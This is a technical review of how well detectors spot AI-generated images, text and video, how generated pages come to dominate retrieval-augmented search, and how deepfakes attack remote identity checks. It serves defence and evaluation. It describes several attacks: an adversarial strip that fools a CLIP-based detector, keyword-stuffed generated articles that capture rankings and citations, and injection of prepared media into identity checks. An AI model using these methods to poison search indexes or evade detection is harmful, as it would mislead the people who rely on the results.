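| Detector | Accuracy, familiar generators | Accuracy, unfamiliar generators | Sensitivity, unfamiliar generators | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR (pixel patterns) | 84.6% | 65.8% | 40% | 8.8% |
| UnivFD (pretrained vision-language features) | 77.8% | 76.1% | 69% | 17.3% |
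| PGC (cues in patches of the image) | 93.1% | 80.9% | 72% | 9.8% |
| IVT-Guard (staged training) | 98.8% | 93.5% | 88% | 1.3% |

NPR lost almost 19 points on unfamiliar generators despite the variety in its training data. UnivFD lost less than two points, which suggests that pretrained features carry over better. However, it wrongly flagged one real image in six. An insurer could not use any of the first three detectors at these thresholds.

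IVT-Guard is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, based on Qwen3-VL-8B. Niu and colleagues trained it in three stages:

1. They trained two separate visual encoders, one for images and one for video, to tell real items from generated ones. The visual part of an ordinary vision-language model mainly learns what a picture shows, and may ignore faint traces of how it was made.
2. They froze these encoders, added their features to those that the main model receives, and fine-tuned the main model to write out its reasons and then a verdict.
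3. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight answers for each item and gets a reward for each one.

The reward is

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × consistency

A smaller language model receives the reasons without the verdict and classifies which verdict they support. The consistency term is 1 if this classification, the verdict and the truth all agree. It is negative if the classification and the verdict disagree.

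The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on unfamiliar generators as training is added.

| Training | Images | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 48.7% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on reasons and verdicts | 86.0% | 54.2% | 97.5% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 92.3% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| All three stages | 93.5% | 82.8% | 98.0% |

The extra encoders matter most for video, while text gains almost nothing beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

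The paper also reports results on unfamiliar images for a different model, InternVL3.5-8B. The model scored 57.2% before training, only 59.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on written reasons, and 73.0% after fine-tuning on verdicts alone. The first two stages reached 90.6%. The paper includes the jump from 59.6% to 90.6%, but 73.0% is a fairer baseline.

Niu and colleagues think that written reasons make the verdict harder to learn because a long explanation contains many words to predict and only one of them is the verdict. But giving the verdict more weight in training raised the accuracy only to 60.6%, so this is probably not the only cause. Whatever the cause, a developer who needs only a verdict should first try training on plain labels, which are also much cheaper to collect.

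IVT-Guard's results do not carry over to every collection. On GenBuster++, an outside set of images, its accuracy was 66.3%, below the 72.4% of an older detector. It also flagged 14% of real videos. The 1.3% rate for real images is based on only 5 errors in 400, so the true rate could be close to 3%.

Niu and colleagues also kept only pairs of real and generated images with similar content, and they encoded all videos in the same format. Otherwise a detector could score well by recognising the subject or the file type. Other data pipelines could take the same two steps.

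### When the genuine material changes

Only the fakes changed in the art experiment, but new subject matter also changes the human texts, which can cause the opposite error. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model often used for classification, on human and generated texts from nine domains, such as reviews and stories. They tested it on a tenth domain and repeated this until each domain had been held out once, with the same 27 generators throughout.

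On average, the AUROC on the held-out domains was 0.934, but the sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate was only 58.8%, compared with 80.1% on familiar domains. For news summaries, the sensitivity was 27.4%.

In practice, the detector would do worse than these figures suggest. Of 5,000 human texts from held-out domains, 60.4% scored at least 0.95, meaning the detector rated them as almost certainly machine-written. The AUROC can still be high because most generated texts scored even closer to 1. To get the false positive rate down to 1%, a developer has to use human texts from the new domain to set a threshold between 0.95 and 1. A threshold carried over from the old domains could lead to false accusations against most of the human writers.

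Adding training data from other collections helped but did not close the gap. Shen and colleagues therefore tried meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly:

1. Take one of the known domains and adjust a copy of the detector using a few labelled texts from it.
2. Measure the errors that the adjusted copy still makes in that domain.
3. Change the detector's starting point so that the same small adjustment would leave fewer errors, and repeat with other domains.

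For a new domain, the developer adjusts the detector in the same way, here with 10 human and 10 generated texts. This raised average sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate from 58.8% to 62.5%, but sensitivity on answers from an online forum fell from 66.2% to 48.4%. In a further test, using 5 or 50 texts of each kind instead of 10 made almost no difference, which suggests that the gain comes from the better starting point.

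A combination of the original score p₁ and the adapted score p₂ worked better, with an average sensitivity of 69.0%:

score = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂, where w = 2|p₁ − 0.5|

The paper states that the combination improved results in all ten domains, although its table shows a small drop for the forum answers. A bigger problem is that the formula gives the original detector the most weight when that detector is most confident. If p₁ is 0.95 or more, the combined score is at least 0.855, whatever the adapted detector's score. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the combination would still flag the same 60.4% of human texts. The combination ranks texts better, but the developer still needs a new threshold for each domain.

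Ten human texts are too few to establish a 1% false positive rate, and even with 500, the estimate is based on only five errors. An insurer that wants to check accident descriptions should therefore collect several hundred that people are known to have written themselves, and use them to set the threshold.

### Compression, resizing and deliberate attacks

Files also change before they reach a detector. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a service that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak report that detection tools work best on files close to the original, but many of the files sent to the service had passed through social media and messaging apps. A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for the tools to be useful. The tools also failed on a walkie-talkie recording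 from the war in Sudan because its frequencies differed from those in the training data.

Developers can simulate such processing during training by using software to resize an image, compress it or imitate a screenshot, with random settings each time the image comes up. The label stays the same. Developers must treat real and generated images alike, or the detector may learn to use compression as a cue. Thakur and colleagues did not use this kind of augmentation, and their detectors might have done somewhat better with it. anlen and Wojciak cite the Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark, in which open-source detectors improved significantly after further training on fakes collected from circulation. That result supports using realistic training data in general, but it does not isolate the effect of simulated compression.

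Adversarial training prepares a model for adversarial examples. For each training image x with label y, the software searches for the change δ that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(t(x + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L measures its error, and t is the simulated processing. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The training also protects mainly against the kinds of change the search covers.

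Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tested an attack that could change only a strip covering 22% of an image's height, like the caption area of a meme, and each pixel in it by at most 6.3% of its range. The changes had to survive simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. The attack reduced the AUROC of a detector built on CLIP from 0.996 to 0.705 and raised the share of fakes it missed from 5.5% to 78%. A single pattern applied to many images was less effective, but the detector still missed 34.5% of the fakes.

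These numbers are uncertain. A second table for what should be the same test gives an AUROC of 0.938, with 35.6% of fakes missed. The paper also reports an accuracy of 88.5% under the stronger attack, but a detector that misses 78% of the fakes in a balanced test set cannot exceed 61%. The real images came from one collection and the fakes from ten prompts, so the detector may have learned differences between the two sources that are easy to disturb. The direction of the result is still plausible. The study tests no defence, so it cannot show how much of the lost performance adversarial training would recover.

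### Letting the system abstain

The text detector would have gained almost nothing from the simplest form of abstention, which is to refer every item with a score near the middle to a person. On held-out domains, 99.4% of its scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95, and only 69% of those classifications were correct. Referring the rest would have sent about 60 of 10,000 texts to a person and left about 3,000 errors, nearly all of them human-written texts labeled as machine-generated.

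Deliberate attacks make a detector's confidence even less reliable. In tests by Budhkar and colleagues, attacks raised the average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy from 0.17 to 0.25.

Abstention is safer when it depends on conditions that the developer can check independently of the score. Some of the WITNESS experts declined cases because the quality was too low for a reliable result. An insurer's system could likewise abstain when a picture is smaller than any in the detector's test set, when it has gone through a messaging app, or when a monitor finds that it resembles nothing in the reference sample. The insurer can then ask the customer for a new photograph before involving an assessor.

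The developer should test a rule on generators and domains absent from training, and report both the share of items the system still decides on and the error rate among them. A rule that refers 20% of claims is worth having only if it removes much more than 20% of the errors.

### General assistants asked to spot fakes

Many companies will ask a general assistant instead of training a detector. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 vision-language models on 66 real portraits and 132 versions of them made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Each model saw four labelled examples, then judged one portrait at a time, giving a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults judged portraits from the same set.

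| Observer | AI portraits detected | Real portraits called AI | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 58.3% |
| Adults | 84.7% | 14.3% | 85.2% |

The title's claim holds for GPT-5.6 Sol, since people in their twenties averaged 88.5%. Claude Fable 5 did about as well as those people in this run, and its average over five other sets of examples was higher than theirs. But its false positive rate would be a serious problem for an insurer, because if 1% of portraits were fake, only about 4% of the portraits it flagged would be fake. GPT-5.6 Sol had one false positive in 66 portraits, so its true rate could be as high as about 8%.

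The answers were also unstable. When Kim and colleagues changed the four labelled examples, the models' answers changed at least once over six runs for about a quarter of the images. Some of these changes were random, because answers could differ even with an identical prompt.

Average confidence is closer to accuracy in newer models. Llama 4 Maverick had an average confidence of 87.5 and an accuracy of 58.3%, while for GPT-5.6 Sol the two differed by 0.1 points. Abstention also requires confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was 8.5 points lower on wrong answers, compared with two points or less for most of the models tested in June.

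The reasons models write for their verdicts are poor evidence that the verdicts are correct, so a claims handler should not treat a fluent explanation as a second piece of evidence. Models often described skin as too smooth. Verdicts that cited this were correct 24 points more often than average on AI portraits but 78 points less often on real ones, because the phrase mostly accompanied the verdict "AI", whether or not that verdict was right. Training on written reasons could reinforce this pattern. For Niu and colleagues' dataset, a model wrote the first draft of each explanation after seeing the correct label, so it could argue for an answer it already had.

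Synthetic pictures of damaged objects seem to be much harder to detect than synthetic portraits. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, including flaws such as bad lighting, and six generators made new pictures from the descriptions. Four assistants, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never called a genuine photograph fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The 136 human participants were right 64.8% of the time overall and did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

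The two studies differ in subject and in how recent their assistants were. Kim and colleagues used portraits from July 2025 and models released up to a year later. The portraits had been online since August 2025 in files that revealed which were real, so the newer models may have been trained on them. Tan and colleagues used some of the best generators of the time, but their assistants were older than the best performers in Kim and colleagues' study.

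Qwen3-VL-235B appears in both studies and in the tests by Niu and colleagues, though the versions may differ. Its balanced accuracy on the portraits was 87.1%, which means it detected at least 74% of the fakes. On Niu and colleagues' images, it detected about 90% of those from LlamaGen but only 12.5% of those from Qwen-Image. The average for the four assistants implies that it detected at most about 24% of the hardest legal images. A single score for how well an assistant recognises AI images is therefore of little use to an insurer, which has to test the assistant on its own kind of photograph and on images from current generators.

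Asking several assistants would add little, because Tan and colleagues found that the four models tended to make the same mistakes. Human errors were largely unrelated to the models' errors, so a human reviewer is in principle the better second check, except for generators on which people do no better than guessing.

### Assistants that have another task

In all of these tests, the prompt is a question about where the item came from, and about half or more of the items are fake. None of the studies covers an assistant that writes claim letters and is told to describe the damage in a photograph, with no hint that the picture may be generated. The assistants in the legal study accepted most of the hardest fakes even when asked directly, so an assistant without a warning will probably accept at least as many.

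An insurer could test its own assistant with 200 old claims that an assessor has confirmed. It would generate a synthetic version of each photograph and give the assistant both versions in separate conversations, with its normal instructions. It would then count how often the assistant raises doubts about each version, and compare the estimates and payment recommendations. Repeating the test with a one-sentence warning would show how many more fakes the assistant detects and how many more genuine photographs it raises doubts about.

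A pipeline can also ask a model about each photograph's origin in a separate step, before the assistant starts on the claim, and keep the answer with the file. This takes one extra model call per photograph, but the pipeline no longer depends on the assistant raising the question unprompted. The task becomes judging origin when asked, which is easier and is what the experiments measure.

### How long the gains last

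Researchers would have to test the same detector against each new generation of generators to learn how quickly it becomes outdated. Thakur and colleagues' experiment covers one such step, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already dates from 2024. Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Epstein and colleagues that comes closer. In that study, adding each newly released generator's output to the training data improved detection of later generators, but major changes in architecture still reduced accuracy.

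Fresh labelled data can make detectors much more accurate. When Shen and colleagues trained their detector further on labelled essays from a domain it had not seen, its accuracy at separating human, generated and mixed texts in that domain rose from 72.7% to 91.5%.

How often to retrain depends on how quickly people adopt new generators. Suppose an insurer receives 100 fake photographs a month, and its detector catches 99.7% of fakes from known generators and 56.8% from new ones, as the CLIP detector did. If the share from new generators grows by 10 percentage points each month after the last training, the detector misses about 4 additional fakes in the first month, 9 in the second and 13 in the third. Over a year, it misses roughly 320 additional fakes with yearly retraining, 180 with half-yearly retraining and 100 with quarterly retraining. If each missed fake costs £500, moving from yearly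 to quarterly retraining saves about £110,000, so it is worthwhile financially if the three extra rounds cost less than that. This assumes that every round restores the original sensitivity, which may be too optimistic.

Thakur and colleagues generated each test image in 3.2 seconds. At that rate, one graphics processor can generate 10,000 images in about nine hours, and retraining only the detector's final layer is quick. Collecting suitable genuine photographs and checking the new version probably takes more effort. The insurer should keep fakes from older generators in the training set, since fraudsters can still use old tools. Before each release, it should test the detector on every generator so far and on recent photographs of known origin, and then set the threshold again.

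## Experiments on search systems that index generated text

Many assistants look up documents before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) traces the method to a 2020 paper by researchers from Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University. They wanted to reduce the weaknesses of language models used alone, which give no sources and are expensive to update after training. A RAG system works in three steps:

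1. Software collects documents and stores them in an index, which makes them quick to search.
2. A ranker scores the documents against a query and selects the best, often ten.
3. A language model receives the query and the selected documents, and writes an answer that may cite them.

Suppose a claims handler asks such a system whether a car needs its camera recalibrated after a windscreen replacement. If most of the top results are generated articles that wrongly claim it doesn't, the model will probably repeat the error. Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, but a page can change a search system's answers as soon as the system indexes it. The damage is also easier to undo, because deleting the page is enough.

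### How a ranker scores documents

Keyword ranking compares the words in the query with those in the document. In BM25, the most common formula of this kind, each query word adds

log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)] × (k + 1)f / (k(1 − b + bL) + f)

Here N is the number of documents, n is the number that contain the word, f is how often the word occurs in this document, and L is the document's length relative to the average. The developer sets the constants k and b. In an index of a million pages, the first factor is 9.2 for a word found on 100 pages and 2.2 for a word found on 100,000, so rare words count for more. With k = 1.2 and a page of average length, the second factor is 1 for one occurrence and only 1.8 for five. So an author who wants a page to rank well gains more from including every rare word that searchers are likely to use than from repeating one of them.

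A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings, then scores how well the embeddings match. It can connect a query containing "windscreen" with a document that uses "windshield". A language model can also rank documents by processing them together with the query, but this is slow and expensive for a large index.

### Retrieval collapse

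*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a two-stage failure, which it calls retrieval collapse. Well-made generated pages first take over the search results, and then false or low-quality pages get in too. The researchers, who work at the internet company NAVER, tested each stage separately.

The researchers took 1,000 queries with human-checked answers from MS MARCO, a public collection for testing search systems, and fetched ten Google results for each. In the first stage, GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, wrote 20 articles per query. Each article combined a random selection of the ten pages, and the researchers prompted the model to write like a search-optimisation specialist and include the pages' rare keywords. They added the articles one at a time, growing each query's pool from 10 pages to 30. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano picked the top ten pages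 from the pool, GPT-5-nano used them to write an answer, and the larger GPT-5-mini compared that answer with the human-checked one.

| Generated share of the pool | BM25: share of top ten | BM25: share of citations | BM25: correct answers | GPT-5-nano ranker: share of top ten | GPT-5-nano ranker: share of citations | GPT-5-nano ranker: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
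| 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

An unbiased ranker would have given generated articles the same share of the top ten as they had of the pool, but both rankers gave them more. The 43% in the second row is close to the maximum of 50%, since the pool held only five generated articles and an average of 4.3 of them reached the top ten. The answering model then cited generated articles even more often than the ranker selected them.

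These pools are tiny compared with a real index. If a query matches 1,000 pages and 5% of them are generated, those 50 pages could more than fill the top ten results. A much smaller share of generated pages might therefore be enough to dominate real search results, although Yu and colleagues say their findings still need testing on the live web.

Accuracy hardly changed, partly because the generated articles were good. The judge rated 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the Google pages. Assuming the ranker chose typical pages of each kind, the share of correct pages in the BM25 top ten rose from 52% to about 64%, but the answers did not improve. The new articles probably repeated what the ten pages already contained. GPT-5-nano may also have known many answers from its training. Running it without documents would test this.

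Yu and colleagues conclude that source diversity collapsed, though they measured only the share of generated text. Their conclusion is still reasonable because all 20 articles came from the same ten pages. If one of those pages gives an outdated repair price, several articles may repeat it, and the answering model will receive what looks like agreement.

For the second stage, a model wrote clickbait articles without using the Google pages and then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. BM25 ranked these articles in 14% of the top ten places when they made up a third of the pool, 24% when they made up half, and 19% when they made up two-thirds. The GPT-5-nano ranker never put them in more than 0.1% of those places. Even with BM25, they received at most 0.5% of the citations.

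The ranker was probably reacting to something other than the false claims, so this result does not show that a language model can recognise false pages. The judge rated 38% of the falsified articles as correct. By the last round, each query had on average about eight falsified articles that the judge rated as correct and five Google pages that it did not, and the ranker still chose the Google pages almost every time. It may have rejected the falsified articles because of their clickbait style or because they covered the query less well. A better test would take the good articles from the first stage and change only their facts.

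In this second test, accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the falsified articles. But accuracy with the GPT-5-nano ranker also varied, between 66.6% and 69.0%, while its top ten results contained almost no falsified articles, so much of the 2.6-point drop with BM25 could be chance.

### Unchecked originals and one model family

Yu and colleagues count all Google results as original and describe no check that people wrote them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. If 16% of the Google results were also generated, the increase in the generated share of the BM25 top ten would be smaller but still very large, from 16% to 84% instead of from 0% to 81%.

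The use of one model family is a more serious weakness. GPT-5-nano generated the articles, ranked them and wrote the answers. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) cites several studies in which language models overrated generated text when they acted as judges. A preference of GPT models for their own text cannot be the main cause of the shift in the top ten, because BM25, which uses no language model, produced nearly the same shift. Such a preference could help explain why the answering model cited so many generated articles, and why GPT-5-mini rated them correct more often than the Google pages. This objection applies less to the accuracy of the answers, because the judge compared them with human-checked references. Yu and colleagues report no run with models from another family, which would be the obvious control.

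### Where source bias comes from

Source bias is a search model's tendency to rank generated text above human-written text with the same meaning. Dai and colleagues first reported it in dense retrievers in 2024. Researchers usually test for it by having a language model rewrite each human-written document, putting both versions in one index, and comparing their ranks.

*Perplexity Trap* attributes retrievers' bias toward generated text to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Generated text tends to be more predictable than human text, and most dense retrievers are built from language models trained to predict words. The retriever may therefore score predictable text as more relevant.

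Two papers from 2026 give more weight to a later training step. Developers usually train a retriever on queries paired with a passage that people have marked as relevant, adjusting the retriever until that passage scores higher than others. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers before and after this step. The table shows how often the retriever Contriever ranked each version of the correct passage first when searching NQ320K, a collection of questions and answers.

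| Relevance training | Human version first | Generated version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| NQ320K, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| NQ320K, passages rewritten by Llama 2 | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Training on MS MARCO reversed Contriever's preference, and whether it was trained on human or rewritten passages from NQ320K changed the preference even more. One exception was a version of another retriever, AugTriever, which slightly preferred human passages in NQ320K after training on MS MARCO.

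Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections in which half of the passages were generated. They scored each retriever by subtracting the generated share of the top five results from the human share, weighting position i by 1/log₂(1 + i) so that higher places count more. Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, and all five favoured generated text in every collection, though not always by a statistically significant margin. These five had an average score of about −0.10, meaning that generated text took about 55% of the weighted places and human text about 45%. The other eight retrievers had mixed preferences.

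The researchers then trained three of those eight on MS MARCO. After training, 38 of 42 combinations of retriever and collection showed a preference for generated text. The paper describes this as a consistent shift, but in eight combinations that preference had been stronger before training. Relevance training seems to replace large, erratic preferences with a smaller one that usually favours generated text.

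The cause may be a difference in style between the passages that people marked as relevant and the rest. In MS MARCO, relevant passages are slightly more predictable and use slightly rarer words, and generated passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. Huang, Bi and colleagues show mathematically how a retriever can learn this. For a query q and a passage with meaning m and style a, the best score under the usual training method is, up to a constant for each query,

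score = log[P₊(m|q) / P₋(m|q)] + log[P₊(a|q, m) / P₋(a|q, m)]

P₊ describes the relevant passages and P₋ the passages used as wrong answers in training. Suppose, among passages with the same meaning, 60% of the relevant ones and 40% of the wrong answers have a polished style. A polished passage then gains log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and an unpolished one loses the same amount, although the two are equally useful to the reader.

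Perplexity appears to be only a small part of this difference in style. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, so it accounts for at most about 0.1% of their variation. Xion and Nejdl found that a retriever gave the higher score to the version that was more predictable to that retriever at a rate close to chance, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on scientific claims. Huang, Bi and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor and not the only cause.

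### Keyword ranking and the wording of queries

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested BM25 and three similar methods on eight collections that Llama 3 had rewritten. With human-written queries, all four methods favoured human-written documents. When GPT-4 rephrased the queries, the preference shrank in every collection and reversed in some.

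The proposed explanation is that these methods reward documents whose word frequencies are close to those in the queries. Differences in this match predicted the preference, with correlations of at least 0.93. The effect matters for RAG because the language model often writes the search query. Changing the query-writing step can therefore make a system return more generated pages, even if the index and the ranker stay the same.

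In the NAVER experiment, BM25 favoured generated articles even though people had written the queries. The difference probably comes from how the articles were generated. Llama 3 only rephrased existing documents, while GPT-5-nano combined several pages and was told to include their rare keywords, which carry the most weight in BM25. Keyword ranking gives little protection from pages written to rank well.

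### Corrections and what they cost

One way to reduce the preference for generated text is to change the wrong answers in the training data. Developers normally include hard negatives, which are passages that a search system finds for the query but that nobody has marked as relevant. Huang, Bi and colleagues instead used only passages that were relevant to other queries, so that right and wrong answers had a similar style. The average preference for generated text shrank from −0.097 to −0.023.

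Results became somewhat less relevant, with NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the first five results are ordered, falling from 0.493 to 0.475 on average. The score did not fall on MS MARCO's main test queries, but it fell from 0.706 to 0.640 on a smaller set of queries for the same passages. Some bias also remained, including a score of −0.182 on a collection of COVID-19 research.

Another correction needs no retraining. The developer takes 1,100 pairs of human and generated passages with the same meaning, averages the differences between their embeddings, and scales the result to length 1. Software then removes this direction n from the embedding v of every passage in the index:

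v′ = v − (v · n)n

The remaining bias ranged from 13% of the original for one retriever to 68% for another. The correction can also overshoot. On a collection of scientific claims, it changed one retriever's bias from −0.025 to +0.095. The calculation takes little compute, but it may reduce relevance, because n overlaps with the direction that separates relevant passages from others. A developer should measure NDCG before and after applying the correction.

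*Perplexity Trap* proposes a correction called CDC, which adjusts scores according to each document's perplexity. Huang, Bi and colleagues compared CDC directly with their own embedding method and found that CDC left 64.5% of the bias, while the embedding method left 51.2%. Dai and colleagues have also proposed training the generator to write passages that do not trigger the bias, but a search company does not control the models other people use to write web pages.

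Completely correcting a search system's bias toward generated text would do little to offset the volume of that text in the index. If generated text makes up 55% of the results from a balanced index, the bias multiplies the odds of a generated result by about 1.2. If two-thirds of the index is generated and this factor stays the same, generated text will make up about 71% of the results with the bias and 67% without it.

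Yu and colleagues suggest filtering documents before they enter the index, for example by flagging fluent pages that cite few sources. Perplexity alone would be a poor filter. In MS MARCO, generated passages are more predictable than human ones by 0.27 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of only about 0.58 if both follow bell curves of equal width. Relevant passages are also more predictable than the rest, by 0.21 standard deviations, so the filter would tend to remove them too.

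### What to record and monitor

Accuracy is a poor indicator of retrieval collapse. With 1,000 test questions, its margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and in the first NAVER experiment accuracy never changed by more than that, even as the generated share of the top ten results rose from zero to about 80%. Yu and colleagues therefore measure the generated share in the pool, among the retrieved documents and among the cited ones. An insurer can do the same for its own index. A rise in the pool share means that more generated pages are entering the index, while a rise only among retrieved pages suggests that the ranker or the queries are responsible.

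If a detector supplies these figures, the insurer has to measure the detector's error rates separately at each point. Rankers tend to select polished human pages, which a detector may mistake for generated ones. The ranker would then appear to favour generated pages even if it did not.

Experiments should measure source diversity separately. One option is the effective number of sources, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of results from source i. Ten results from ten independent publishers give a value of 10. If eight come from one operator and the other two from separate publishers, the value falls to about 1.5, even if all ten have different web addresses. Pages that rewrite the same original should count as one source, whoever published them.

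To calculate these figures, the pipeline has to store each document's website and operator, the date the crawler first found it, any evidence that a model wrote it, and the earlier pages it seems to derive from. The search log should show which documents the ranker returned, which the model cited, and whether a person or a model wrote the query.

The passages used to train the retriever need the same record of origin. If an insurer trains its next retriever on the results that claims handlers clicked, and most of the top results are generated, the training data will be mostly generated too. In Xion and Nejdl's experiment, training on generated text strongly biased Contriever towards it.

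The insurer can also run a sample of queries twice, once on the full index and once on documents of known origin, such as manufacturers' repair manuals and its own price lists. A claims handler should check which answer is right when the two differ. If they agree, the generated pages have at least not changed the answer.

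## Independent tests and reported attacks on identity checks

A bank that verifies a new customer online can choose which app takes the pictures and what the customer has to do in front of the camera, whereas a search company cannot control how people write web pages. Governments and laboratories have also tested remote identity checks against fakes more thoroughly than any other deployed use of AI.

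### From the camera to the decision

In a typical check, the customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. An app sends both to a server, which checks whether the document is genuine, whether a live person was in front of the camera, and whether the face matches the portrait on the document. The server then accepts the customer, rejects them or refers the case to staff.

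In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows a fake face, voice or document to a genuine camera or microphone, for example by wearing a mask or playing a video on a second screen. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the signal with prepared media. At a conference of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics named three places where this can happen: the camera feed, the app or device, and the connection between the app and the remote service that decides. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports that he also said vendors disagree about how much of this path they are responsible for. Some consider the data outside their scope once their app has processed it, so a buyer should ask who protects the rest of the path.

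Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* separates three defences that buyers tend to confuse.

| Defence | What it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness check, or presentation attack detection | The camera | Prepared video that never passed through the camera |
| Deepfake detection | The content of the picture | A genuine recording of the victim |
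| Injection attack detection | The device and the connection | A mask in front of a genuine camera |

### Counting accepted attacks

Testers of liveness checks report two error rates defined in ISO/IEC 30107-3. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects. An APCER of 3% corresponds to a sensitivity of 97%, and the BPCER is the false positive rate. Buyers need both figures because a system that rejects everyone has an APCER of 0%.

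A test with few attacks leaves a wide range of possible rates. Suppose a laboratory attacks a system 300 times and never succeeds. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300. The highest p that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 1%. For n attacks without a success, the limit is roughly 3/n, so the laboratory would need about 3,000 failed attacks to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

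This assumes that the attacks are independent. If the laboratory used ten masks 30 times each, and a given mask either always works or never does, it has effectively run only ten trials, and up to about 26% of such masks could still work.

A 1% rate matters more when a fraudster can easily try again. In Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts from the European Association for Biometrics say that presentation attacks are mostly manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject media can repeat it many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Limiting attempts per device or account is therefore a useful defence even if the classifier stays the same.

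### The US government's tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran its Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025 at a test facility in Maryland. DHS tested the three parts of an identity check separately, evaluating 16 face-matching systems, 7 document validators and 18 liveness checks. The table shows the results DHS presented in September 2026, as reported in Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

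| Part of the check | Genuine users who passed (median system) | Fraud detected |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching | 99% | 99.99% of impostors, in over 7.8 million attempts |
| Liveness | 96% | 53% of the most successful kind of attack (median system) |
| Document validation | 79% | 87% of fraudulent IDs (median system) |

DHS also reported that about one in four legitimate users failed to complete the whole process. This matches the product of the three pass rates, 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.79, which is about 75%.

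The detection rates do not combine in the same way, because a fraudster may have to defeat only one of the three parts. Someone who puts their own portrait on a forged ID can show their own live face, which will match. Only document validation can stop this person, and the median system would let 13% of such forgeries through. Someone who has stolen a genuine ID and made a mask of its owner mainly has to get past the liveness check. The near-perfect score for face matching is therefore of little use in predicting whether either attack would succeed.

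Even face matching is weaker against a fraudster who chooses a victim demographically similar to themselves. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher for such impostors, and that only 7 of the 16 systems had acceptable rates for them.

DHS tested 6 active liveness systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which analyse the image without further instructions. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of the passive systems met the threshold for accepted attacks. DHS published the results under aliases, but three liveness vendors identified themselves.

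| Vendor and type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | below 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 6% |

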